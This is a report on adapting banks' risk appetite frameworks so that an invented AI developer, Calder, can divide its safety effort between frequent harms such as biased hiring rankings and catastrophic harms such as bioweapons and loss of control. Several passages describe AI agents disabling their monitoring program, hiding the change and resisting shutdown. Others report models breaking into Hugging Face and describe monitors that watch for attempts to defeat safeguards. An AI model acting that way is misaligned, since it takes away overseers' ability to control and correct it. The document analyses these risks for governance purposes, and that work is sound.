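# Using risk appetite frameworks to divide AI developers' safety effort between frequent and catastrophic harms

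## Risk appetite frameworks and the harms an AI developer has to weigh

The safety effort of a company that develops advanced AI consists of the staff, computing power and testing time it uses to prevent its systems from doing harm, and the delay it accepts before releasing a model. Every company runs short of all four. An engineer who spends a month working on biased answers cannot spend that month testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Each company therefore decides, on purpose or by default, how much effort goes to harms that happen every day and how much to harms that may never happen.

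A risk appetite framework is the set of policies, limits and assigned responsibilities that a bank uses to decide in advance how much risk it will accept and to check whether it is keeping to that decision. Financial supervisors pressed large banks to adopt such frameworks after the 2008 crisis. The method may not suit an AI developer as well, because a bank mostly measures its risks in money that it could itself lose, while an AI developer's worst risks fall on other people.

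### Bias, misuse and loss of control

Calder is an imaginary developer, and all its figures are invented. It sells a general-purpose AI model to businesses and the public. It employs 100 people on safety and has eight weeks for testing before its next release.

Employers use Calder's model to sort job applications, and the model ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names a little below equally qualified rivals. Each instance of this bias is small (somebody misses an interview and never learns why), but there are thousands a week. Calder's staff can measure the effect by swapping the names on identical applications.

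Misuse means that a person uses the model for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster might use it to write messages that appear to come from a bank's security department and trick a pensioner into handing over her savings.

Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. Calder runs hundreds of copies of its model as agents that write the company's software. It would lose control if the agents disabled the program that monitors them, hid the change from staff, and kept running after staff tried to shut them down.

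*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists biased outputs, deceptive content and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks of the most capable systems. For dividing up safety effort, the frequency and severity of a harm matter more than its type. Frequent harms are small in each case, while catastrophic harms are rare or have never happened but would be enormous. Bias is mostly a frequent harm and loss of control mostly a catastrophic one, but misuse can be either. A fraudster using a model to write messages is a frequent harm, whereas a small group using the same model to design and release a pathogen would be a catastrophic one. A company that gives "misuse" a single budget therefore leaves its misuse team to decide the balance between the two when it chooses what to work on next.

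The banks' method is attractive because it starts with how much of each risk the organisation is prepared to accept. Two easier rules would divide Calder's effort badly. If Calder assigned staff according to complaints, nearly everyone would work on bias and fraud, since nobody files a complaint about an attack that has not happened. If it assigned them according to the worst outcome anyone can imagine, all 100 people would work on catastrophic harms and none would work on harms to job applicants.

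### From a board's statement to a trader's limit

The usual terms come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The Board wrote the principles mainly for banks whose failure would endanger the rest of that system. A hypothetical bank illustrates how the terms relate.

Risk capacity is the most risk an organisation can bear before it fails or breaks its obligations. The Board's definition includes regulators' requirements and duties to depositors, shareholders and customers among those obligations, and it also lists technical systems and expertise as constraints. The invented bank has $10 billion of capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Regulators require it to keep at least $8 billion, so it can lose $2 billion without breaching that requirement.

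Risk appetite is the total amount and the kinds of risk the organisation decides in advance to accept, within that capacity. The bank's directors decide to accept a loss of $1 billion in a very bad year, which leaves a margin of another $1 billion. They record this decision in a document they approve, called the risk appetite statement. The Financial Stability Board wants the statement to contain sentences as well as numbers, because some risks, such as damage to reputation, money laundering and unethical practices, are hard to quantify. The sentences should explain why the bank takes on or avoids a kind of risk.

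A tolerance threshold is the maximum acceptable level of one particular risk. The Board noted that "appetite", "tolerance" and "limits" are used with slightly different meanings, and kept only "appetite" and "limits". But it also asked banks to set a maximum for each material risk, and we need a name for that maximum. *A Risk Appetite Framework in Central Banking* (Andrade, 2021) describes tolerances as boundaries around the desired appetite, usually in finer detail than the appetite itself. One example from Andrade, who heads risk management at Portugal's central bank, is a requirement that breaches of investment limits leave the bank with unwanted financial exposures fewer than 15 times a year, which allows for some failures.

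Ideally, a threshold combines a probability and a severity over a stated period. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The invented bank's directors accept at most a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing more than $300 million on trading.

Traders cannot act on that sentence, so the bank needs risk limits, which divide the total among teams and activities. Its risk staff model a market shock so severe that they expect one about once a century. In that shock, the share desk may lose up to $150 million, the currency desk $90 million and the government-bond desk $60 million. Before buying, a bond trader can check whether the purchase would push the desk's loss in the modelled shock past $60 million. The three limits add up to $300 million, so the bank stays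 within its total even if every desk loses its full limit on the same day. The Financial Stability Board asks banks to look for losses that can add up across business lines in this way.

If the bond desk finds a trade that needs a limit of $80 million, the bank can move $20 million of the currency desk's limit to the bond desk and keep the total unchanged, which is one of the options the Board describes. The currency desk will object, and that dispute will happen before anyone has taken the risk.

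The bank divides up permission to take risk in this way, whereas Calder wants to divide up the work of reducing it. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a widely used guide from a group of American accounting and audit associations, links the two: "Every risk could be considered a request for resources." If Calder has a threshold for each harm, it can compare that threshold with the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The case for assigning the next engineer to a harm is strong if the residual risk is far above the threshold and weak if it is well below. This assumes that Calder can estimate the residual risk, which is difficult for a catastrophic harm.

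### Why supervisors wanted this after 2008

*Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (New York Fed, 2009) announced a study by supervisors from seven countries of how weak risk management and internal controls had contributed to the financial crisis. A follow-up report, *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (Senior Supervisors Group, 2010), said that most boards and senior managers had not actively stated an acceptable level of risk, measured it or kept to it. The supervisors also found little evidence that boards received definite information on how their firm's actual position compared with its risk appetite. The firms had rated their own practices as fully or partly in line with what supervisors and the industry recommended.

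For the 2010 report, the supervisors interviewed directors and executives at fourteen global institutions. One firm's risk appetite statement required the board and senior management to understand every risk the firm took. The firm left a profitable line of business because it failed this test, and that line later brought other firms large losses in the crisis. Another firm had halved its subprime holdings because its framework called for shrinking activities outside its core business. These are the firms' own accounts, told with hindsight, and other firms, usually those with less developed frameworks, could not name a decision that theirs had influenced. Still, the first example is the useful one for an AI developer. Its rule set no numerical limit, and it worked because the firm applied it to a profitable business.

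Financial institutions were slow to adopt risk appetite frameworks. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board found that few had frameworks that they and their supervisors could act on and measure. A peer review in early 2013 recommended common definitions, and the principles followed that November.

### Who checks whom, and what AI developers already publish

Limits are of little use if the only people who check them profit from breaking them. Banks therefore use three lines of defence. The first line takes and manages risk, the second challenges the first, and the third audits both. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, identified these lines as business units, risk management teams, and internal audit and control functions. In the invented bank, the bond traders are accountable for their $60 million limit, the chief risk officer's staff independently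 monitor the desk's exposure, and the auditors examine whether breaches are detected and reported to the board. The Financial Stability Board adds that the heads of business units must not interfere with the risk staff's independent duties.

AI developers have their own documents resembling the upper part of this structure. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. Some developers tie their thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but this mostly captures whether a harm is possible and often neglects outside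 conditions such as who is trying to cause it. Two equally capable models pose different risks if anyone can use one but only developer-vetted staff at a few hospitals can use the other. Ziosi and colleagues also consider capability-centred criteria poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights, which leaves bias without an obvious place in these frameworks.

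### Risk to the company and risk to people

The shared vocabulary covers two different ideas of what a risk is. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a product that sells unexpectedly well is a risk in this sense. The standard concerns risks that organisations face. COSO's guide also focuses on the organisation, and covers managing risk while creating, preserving and realising value. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an earlier COSO paper defined risk appetite as the risk an organisation will broadly accept "in pursuit of value".

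An organisation may count the safety of strangers among its objectives. If it does not, harm to a stranger matters to it only when that harm leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer.

Safety engineers start with the people who could be hurt. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, advises people who write safety standards for products of every kind. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. Neither definition includes the manufacturer's profits. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and Guide 51 allows cost effectiveness to be considered in that judgement.

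A company that insures itself against lawsuits has dealt with a risk in the organisation-wide sense, because the insurer now bears the loss, but this does nothing to reduce the harm to the injured person. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues, who take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for content, do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation.

For a firm whose risks fall on outsiders, the choice of definition can reverse its priorities. Suppose biased rankings cost Calder $5 million a year in fines and lost customers, and do $30 million of damage to applicants. Suppose also that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack enabled by Calder's model, and that the attack would do $1 trillion of damage. Calder is worth $20 billion, and it cannot lose more than that.

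| Harm (all figures invented) | Expected yearly loss to Calder | Expected yearly harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Biased job rankings | $5 million | $30 million |
| Mass-casualty attack | $20 billion ÷ 10,000 = $2 million | $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million |

Bias deserves more than twice as much attention as the attack when measured by what Calder stands to lose, but the attack deserves more than three times as much as bias when measured by harm to people. Putting a price on deaths is crude, and the probability is a guess. The reversal does not depend on the exact numbers, though, because Calder can lose at most $20 billion, while the harm to people can exceed that.

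The distortion can also affect frequent harms. If the rejected applicants never find out why they were rejected, they cannot sue, and the $5 million in the first row shrinks towards zero while the $30 million does not change. Banks face a similar problem, and the Financial Stability Board presents its principles as part of an effort to reduce moral hazard, the temptation to take risks that others will pay for. But a bank holds capital that can make good a financial loss, whereas no reserve Calder held could make good the harm to victims of a pathogen.

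The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and says that standards under the Act should address the latter. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope. Including rights makes a practical difference for bias. An applicant who misses out on an interview because of a biased ranking has suffered no injury or property damage, so Guide 51's wording makes it hard to count the ranking as a harm.

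The European draft also has limits. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, which Calder's customers might use its model for, but not the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models. The text could also still change, because the public consultation on it in Germany closed only on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so Calder would have to choose the numbers itself.

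## How AI developers divide their safety effort now

Calder's directors need to know where the company's safety effort goes today before they change how to divide it. Knowing what other developers do would also help, but outsiders can find out only part of that. The largest developers publish long accounts of the catastrophic harms they test for, but they keep their staff numbers and budgets for each type of harm private.

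### What the published frameworks cover

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety framework. Five of them are the most useful comparisons for Calder.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most explicit about which risks its safety policy excludes. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers only catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic says other risks are important too, but it addresses them through its Usage Policy (the rules on what customers may do with its models) and its research on AI's effects on society.

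OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines the boundary with numbers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a far lower threshold. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still describes the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach.

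Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also focus on severe risks and leave other risks to the companies' wider policies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, focused the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework* on malicious use and loss of control.

| Developer and document | Harms covered | Where other harms go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research in fields such as AI and weapons | Usage Policy and societal-impacts research |
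| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Usage rules, misuse investigations and other safety work |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of public opinion; loss of control | Runs alongside the *Preparedness Framework* |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI | Wider AI responsibility and safety practices |
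| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Wider AI governance practices |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Malicious use, chiefly biological, chemical and cyber; loss of control | Bias falls under neither heading |

All of these lists omit biased job rankings and include misuse only when it is catastrophic. The frameworks cover misuse involving a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, while usage policies cover fraud against pensioners. Developers therefore handle misuse under two sets of rules, and none of the frameworks explains how developers weigh one against the other.

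All five developers now cover loss of control in some form, though more tentatively than they cover weapons. OpenAI puts several related abilities, such as resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards, in its "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track as closely as weapons. In its 2026 document, OpenAI calls its loss-of-control levels exploratory, except those for self-improvement. Meta added loss of control only in the second version of its framework.

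In April 2026, Google introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less severe than those in its top category. So far these levels apply to weapons and misaligned AI, which its framework already covered, but not to bias.

Developers may still work on harms that these frameworks don't cover. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI mentions its continuing work on preventing bias in its products and investigating influence operations. But such harms lack a published trigger for holding back a model. OpenAI has committed to delay the release of a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon until safeguards are ready, while the framework contains no similar commitment for a model that ranks foreign-sounding names too low.

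### Are there good reasons for such short lists?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and all the developers above except xAI, set out the reasoning in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It considers a frontier safety framework especially valuable for risks with four features. The model adds to the danger compared with existing tools such as search engines. The harm would be severe and large in scale, such as economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There is a credible route to the harm, even if an unlikely one. The harm could also be sudden or irreversible.

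The argument rests mostly on speed and irreversibility. A developer has to set its rules for pathogen risks in advance, because it cannot wait for an outbreak to learn what those rules should be. Bias in job rankings builds up over weeks, and Calder can measure it, correct the model and measure again. This difference justifies using different methods for the two harms, but not spending less on bias. The Forum does not claim that it does, and describes the frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of broader risk policies.

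The Forum does, however, write that ranking risks by severity and scale lets organisations allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. To do that, a company needs estimates for both frequent and catastrophic harms, and a framework that covers only one kind cannot supply them.

The four features also don't divide Calder's harms as cleanly as they seem to. The Forum worries that sudden harms come without adequate warning, leaving a developer no time to react. But a biased ranking also gives little warning, because the applicant never learns of it, and a two-year delay to the start of a career is hard to reverse. Or suppose fraudsters using Calder's model take $5,000 each from 200,000 people. The total is $1 billion, the same sum as in OpenAI's newer definition, but it comes from 200,000 incidents and so doesn't meet that definition.

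The requirement of added danger also counts against tracking bias more than it should. OpenAI requires a tracked harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Employers discriminated long before 2021, but when firms share a biased model, the harm is new, or at least on a new scale. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but if both firms use Calder's model, she will meet the same prejudice at each.

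OpenAI also requires that a capability be measurable, which is not among the Forum's four criteria. This is practical, because a developer cannot use a threshold to stop a release if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. But the requirement also draws effort towards dangers that already have tests. OpenAI's research categories partly correct this by giving it a place to develop tests for dangers it cannot yet measure well.

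Whether a developer's framework covers manipulation depends heavily on the cut-off it chooses. Google has a threshold for the misuse of manipulative models, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its problems needed solutions across society. A year later OpenAI included manipulation in its legal framework, although it still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI now has two different lists of risks for the same models, largely because of what regulators require.

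The Forum also observes that countries broadly recognise catastrophic risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. This shared recognition makes it easier to write a common threshold for bioweapons. The possible cultural differences are a weaker argument for leaving out discrimination in hiring, which is illegal in the United States and throughout the European Union.

Together, these reasons justify a separate set of rules for catastrophic harms, but they do not determine how many of Calder's 100 people should work under those rules.

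### What is known about actual effort

Research papers are the easiest part of developers' safety effort to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Over time, the companies concentrated more on testing and on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias.

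That is the best available evidence of a shift from frequent to catastrophic harms, but it is rather weak. Alignment research is not only about catastrophe, since the same techniques can make a model less rude or biased. Paper counts also understate the work of product teams relative to that of researchers, because a team may spend a year closing fraudsters' accounts and publish nothing. If a company moved its bias work from a research lab to a product team, the count would fall even if the work had grown.

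*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, sorts 80 papers relevant to safe development by technical approach. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The study defines safe development as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks, so most work on biased rankings would not qualify. Calder can therefore use the mapping to compare methods of preventing catastrophe, but not to compare catastrophe with bias.

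Developers also publish long safety reports when they release a model, and the number of pages on each harm is a rough sign of how much they tested for it. The page counts below come from the tables of contents of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Subject | Pages in Meta's report | Pages in Google's report |
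|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (Google adds radiological and nuclear) | 19 | 12 |
| Cyberattacks | 15 | 7 |
| Manipulation | No separate section | 15 |
| Loss of control | 22 | At least 30 |

Loss of control takes the most space in both documents, even though the frameworks treat it more tentatively than weapons, which may be because it is harder to rule out. A tester can ask a model questions about laboratory work and mark the answers, but to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, she has to describe several indirect experiments and explain why she trusts them. Page counts therefore reflect how hard a risk is to assess as well as how much effort goes into it. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, because Google describes its safeguards against misuse in a separate eight pages, while Meta includes its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse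 in its chapter on those risks.

Meta's report also covers matters outside its framework. It has 23 pages on false refusals and resistance to attacks, 44 on behaviour such as honesty and flattery, and 10 on content safety. The catastrophic subjects fill 56 of the 133 pages of results, or 42 per cent. The report opens with two scorecards containing a total of 47 measurements. Thirty of these fall under the catastrophic headings, and none is labelled as bias or discrimination. Meta describes the scorecards as a selection, so they are evidence of what the company thought worth putting first, but they don't prove that it left bias untested.

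Computing power would be a better measure than pages, and OpenAI has disclosed one figure. In July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, describes a new monitoring system for the company's own training and testing. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also stopped one type of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

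These measures use real resources, almost all of them to address catastrophic harms. The percentage applies only to the monitored work, though, so if that work took up a tenth of a developer's computing power, monitoring would add only 2 per cent to the total.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of AI systems much cleverer than people. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount promised would have become a smaller part of the company's total computing power as it added data centres, because the promise covered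 only what it had secured by July 2023.

The frameworks themselves make vaguer commitments. Meta requires its chief AI officer to give the director of alignment and risk enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work on the risks in its framework. Because the framework sets no number, neither the director nor an outsider can easily show that the company has fallen short.

### Does work on one harm crowd out work on the other?

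Critics of the focus on catastrophe often argue that it distracts people from the harms AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

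Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which hearing about extinction makes the public stop caring about bias. Calder can learn very little from it about budgets, because a participant can mark herself "very concerned" about both harms without giving anything up. The experiments also measured responses to only a few headlines, while a safety department faces years of pressure from executives, regulators and customers.

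Whether a company's extra work on catastrophic harms reduces its work on frequent ones depends on where the extra effort comes from. OpenAI describes its 2026 changes as causing great cost and delay to its frontier research. In that case, the extra safety work drew first on resources for developing new models, and a bias team could have carried on as before. At Calder, whose safety staff stays at 100, each person who moves to loss of control has to leave other safety work. Strauss and colleagues found a decline in the share of papers on bias, which is consistent with either case because that share can fall while the number of people working on bias stays the same.

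Some safety work also reduces both kinds of harm. Making models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, hinders both fraudsters and bioterrorists. A company that counts all of this work toward only one kind of harm will overestimate how much preventing one takes effort away from preventing the other.

### The inventory

Calder cannot learn from published information how to divide its safety effort, or even how its rivals divide theirs, so it has to start with its own records. For each harm, it needs to list the person responsible, the staff, the computing power, and the decisions that the work delayed or changed.

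Calder's safety managers estimate how their people spent the last three months, counting two half-time people as one. Engineers add up computing power from the company's machine logs. For decisions, the managers review release records and accept only cases where somebody can show what the company would otherwise have done.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Owner | Staff | Share of safety computing | Decisions delayed or changed in the past year |
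|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | Nobody; split between research and legal | 7 | 2% | None |
| Fraud and other small-scale misuse | Head of misuse | 38 | 18% | Limited bulk messaging by new accounts |
| Weapons and large cyberattacks | Head of misuse | 20 | 30% | Delayed a release by nine days |
| Large-scale manipulation | Nobody | 0 | 0% | None |
| Loss of control | Head of alignment | 15 | 35% | Removed agents' access to the monitoring program |
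| Shared work, such as jailbreak defence | Head of safeguards | 20 | 15% | Postponed a new feature by two weeks |

The 58 people working on misuse had shared one budget until now, so the managers had to split misuse into two rows. The split shows that nearly two-thirds of them work on fraud. The head of misuse chose that allocation, and the directors never decided on it, though it may be a good one.

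The row for shared work prevents double counting. Without it, both the fraud team and the weapons team would claim the 20 people who work on jailbreaks, and the staff column would add up to 120. The inventory has a row for manipulation because Google and OpenAI list that harm and Calder had never considered it. Comparing the inventory with other developers' frameworks is an easy way to find such gaps, but it will miss any harm that all of them leave out, such as biased hiring.

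Leaving shared work aside, Calder has 45 people working on frequent harms and 35 on catastrophic ones. Yet catastrophic harms get 65 per cent of the computing power and frequent harms only 20 per cent. Fraud needs people to review accounts, while tests for loss of control run large models for days. A board that saw only the staff figures or only the computing figures would misjudge the company's priorities.

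The decisions column is the hardest to fill in and the most informative. Seven people work on bias and measure it carefully every quarter, but in a year their measurements changed no decisions. Calder's managers ask whether the results were always acceptable, and learn that the gap between applicants grew in two of the four quarters. The team sent its report to a mailing list because it had no one with the authority to delay a release.

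## Estimating frequent and catastrophic harms on a comparable scale

Calder's directors now know how many people work on each harm, but not how much harm is left after that work. To judge whether seven people on bias and fifteen on loss of control is a sensible split, they need to estimate the remaining harm from both in the same unit. The usual unit is money, which lets people add different kinds of harm together.

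The simplest measure is expected harm, the average yearly harm over a very long run of years like the present one:

Expected yearly harm = events per year × average harm per event

For harms expected less than once a year, the estimate uses a yearly probability instead of a number of events. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $100 billion of damage has an expected harm of $100 million a year. That figure is an average over years, with no damage in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the other.

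### Calder's harm table

Calder's risk staff drop the rough figures they used to compare the company's losses with harm to people. Their new estimates count only harm to outsiders that the existing safeguards don't prevent.

For fraud, the staff use the expected-loss formula from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which multiplies the number of unsafe attempts by the share that safeguards fail to stop and by the loss from each one that gets through. Fraudsters make 500,000 attempts a year with Calder's model. Safeguards stop 90 per cent, and each of the other 50,000 costs its victims $4,000, for a total of $200 million. For bias, the staff use the name-swapping test to estimate that each year the model ranks 2,000,000 applications too low. Most of these applicants would not have got the job anyway, and a few lose months of salary, so the staff estimate an average loss of $100 per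 application.

The two catastrophic rows rest on judgement, because Calder has no such events to count.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Events a year | Harm per event | Expected yearly harm | Average harm in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | 2,000,000 | $100 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Everyday misuse, mostly fraud | 50,000 | $4,000 | $200 million | $200 million |
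| Catastrophic misuse | 1-in-1,000 chance | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Loss of control | 1-in-1,000 chance | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 billion |

The table has no row for large-scale manipulation because nobody at Calder has an estimate for it. Adding up the table therefore counts that harm as zero.

On these figures, the expected harm from loss of control is five times that from bias. But Calder's staff disagree about the probability of loss of control by a factor of 100. The most worried put it at 1 in 100 a year, which makes the expected harm $10 billion a year, and the least worried put it at 1 in 10,000, which makes it $100 million. Loss of control ranks below bias if its probability is under 1 in 5,000, because $1 trillion ÷ 5,000 is $200 million, the expected annual harm from bias. To rank the two harms, the directors only have to decide whether the probability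 is above or below 1 in 5,000.

When estimates of a catastrophe's probability differ, expected harm should be calculated from their average, weighted by how likely each is to be right, rather than from the middle estimate. If 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, the average probability is about 1 in 270, and the expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe is $3.7 billion. Nine-tenths of that comes from the highest estimate. Because the most pessimistic person therefore has the most influence over the result, the directors should examine that person's reasons first.

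### Terrible years and average years

A steady loss of $200 million a year has the same expected harm as a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $200 billion. Many people would consider the second worse, because a society can absorb and correct small losses but not a disaster. Tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, therefore needs its own measure.

Calder could try using the same form as the invented bank's trading threshold, which applied to the loss the bank would exceed in only one year in 100. For loss of control, that figure is zero, because loss of control causes no harm in 99 years out of 100.

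Expected shortfall avoids this problem. It is the average harm in the worst years, here the worst 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 years, the worst 1 per cent is ten years. One of them contains the $1 trillion disaster and nine contain no loss of control, so the average is $100 billion. For an event with a yearly probability *p* of 1 in 100 or less, and harm *s*:

Expected shortfall = *p* × *s* ÷ 0.01

Bias and fraud do about the same harm every year, so their expected shortfall equals their expected harm. For both catastrophic rows, it is 100 times the expected harm. A board that adopts this measure is making a value judgement about how much extra weight disasters deserve, and should say so. The measure also does not settle the dispute over probability. If the chance of losing control is 1 in 10,000, the shortfall drops from $100 billion to $10 billion.

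A frequency-severity curve keeps more of the information by showing the expected number of events a year that cause at least a given amount of harm. Calder expects about 2,050,000 events a year of $100 or more, 50,000 of $4,000 or more, 0.002 of $100 billion or more and 0.001 of $1 trillion or more. The area under the curve is the total expected harm, $1.5 billion a year.

When Calder's staff draw the curve, it is flat between $4,000 and $100 billion, which means they have assumed that no event of intermediate size happens. Yet a criminal who used the model to shut down a hospital's computers might do $20 million of damage. The staff left such attacks out of both rows when they split misuse into "everyday" and "catastrophic".

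### Why a colour-coded matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against severity and colours each cell by priority. Suppose Calder's compliance manager draws one, rating each harm's severity by the total damage it does in a year when it happens.

| Likelihood (invented example) | Under $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over $10 billion |
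|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Amber | Red: bias, fraud | Red |
| Between 1 in 100 and every year | Green | Amber | Red |
| Less than 1 in 100 | Green | Green | Amber: catastrophic misuse, loss of control |

Bias is rated red and loss of control only amber, although loss of control has five times the expected harm. Loss of control also shares a cell with catastrophic misuse, which has a tenth of the expected harm. The manager could recolour the bottom-right cell red, but then all four harms would be red and the directors would have no ranking.

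In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a mathematical analysis of such grids, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that these faults are general to the method. According to Talbot's summary of the paper, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Matrices perform worst when probability falls as severity rises, as it does when a company compares frequent small harms with rare enormous ones. In such cases a random ranking can beat the matrix, according to the management blog Eight to Late's (2009) account of Cox's proof.

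The practical damage may be smaller than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's warning on infections from tainted blood, where the more common risks were milder. They confirmed the problem but found that it was limited in that case, and they advised using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them. However, blood services can check a matrix against infection records, and Calder has no similar records for its bottom row.

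### Banks tried to model rare losses and regulators stopped them

Banks have already tried to quantify losses that almost never happen. Operational losses, such as those caused by a rogue trader or a huge legal settlement, come from failures of staff, processes and systems, or from outside events. Under rules that the Basel Committee published in 2004, a bank could choose the advanced measurement approach. According to Marsh's *Basel Committee Proposes New Approach to Operational Risk Capital in Banks*, this approach let banks develop their own models of how much capital to hold, with approval from local regulators.

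In a typical model, the bank sorted its past losses by business line and cause. For each group, it fitted one curve to the number of losses a year and another to their size. A computer then simulated many thousands of years, drawing a number of losses for each year and a size for each loss, and added up each year's losses. The bank had to hold enough capital to cover the losses in 999 years out of 1,000. The rules required only five years of the bank's own records, so banks added other firms' losses and scenarios devised by their staff.

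Data this thin is consistent with very different estimates of extreme losses. In an invented example, a bank suffers ten losses a year above $1 million, and the yearly number above *x* million dollars is 10 ÷ *x*ᵃ. If *a* is 1.2, the bank should see about three losses above $10 million in five years. If *a* is 1.5, it should see one or two. Five years of records cannot distinguish these cases, yet the loss to expect once in 1,000 years is about $2.2 billion in the first and $460 million in the second. Capital is expensive, and a lower estimate would let the bank hold less of it, so the bank has an incentive to prefer 1.5.

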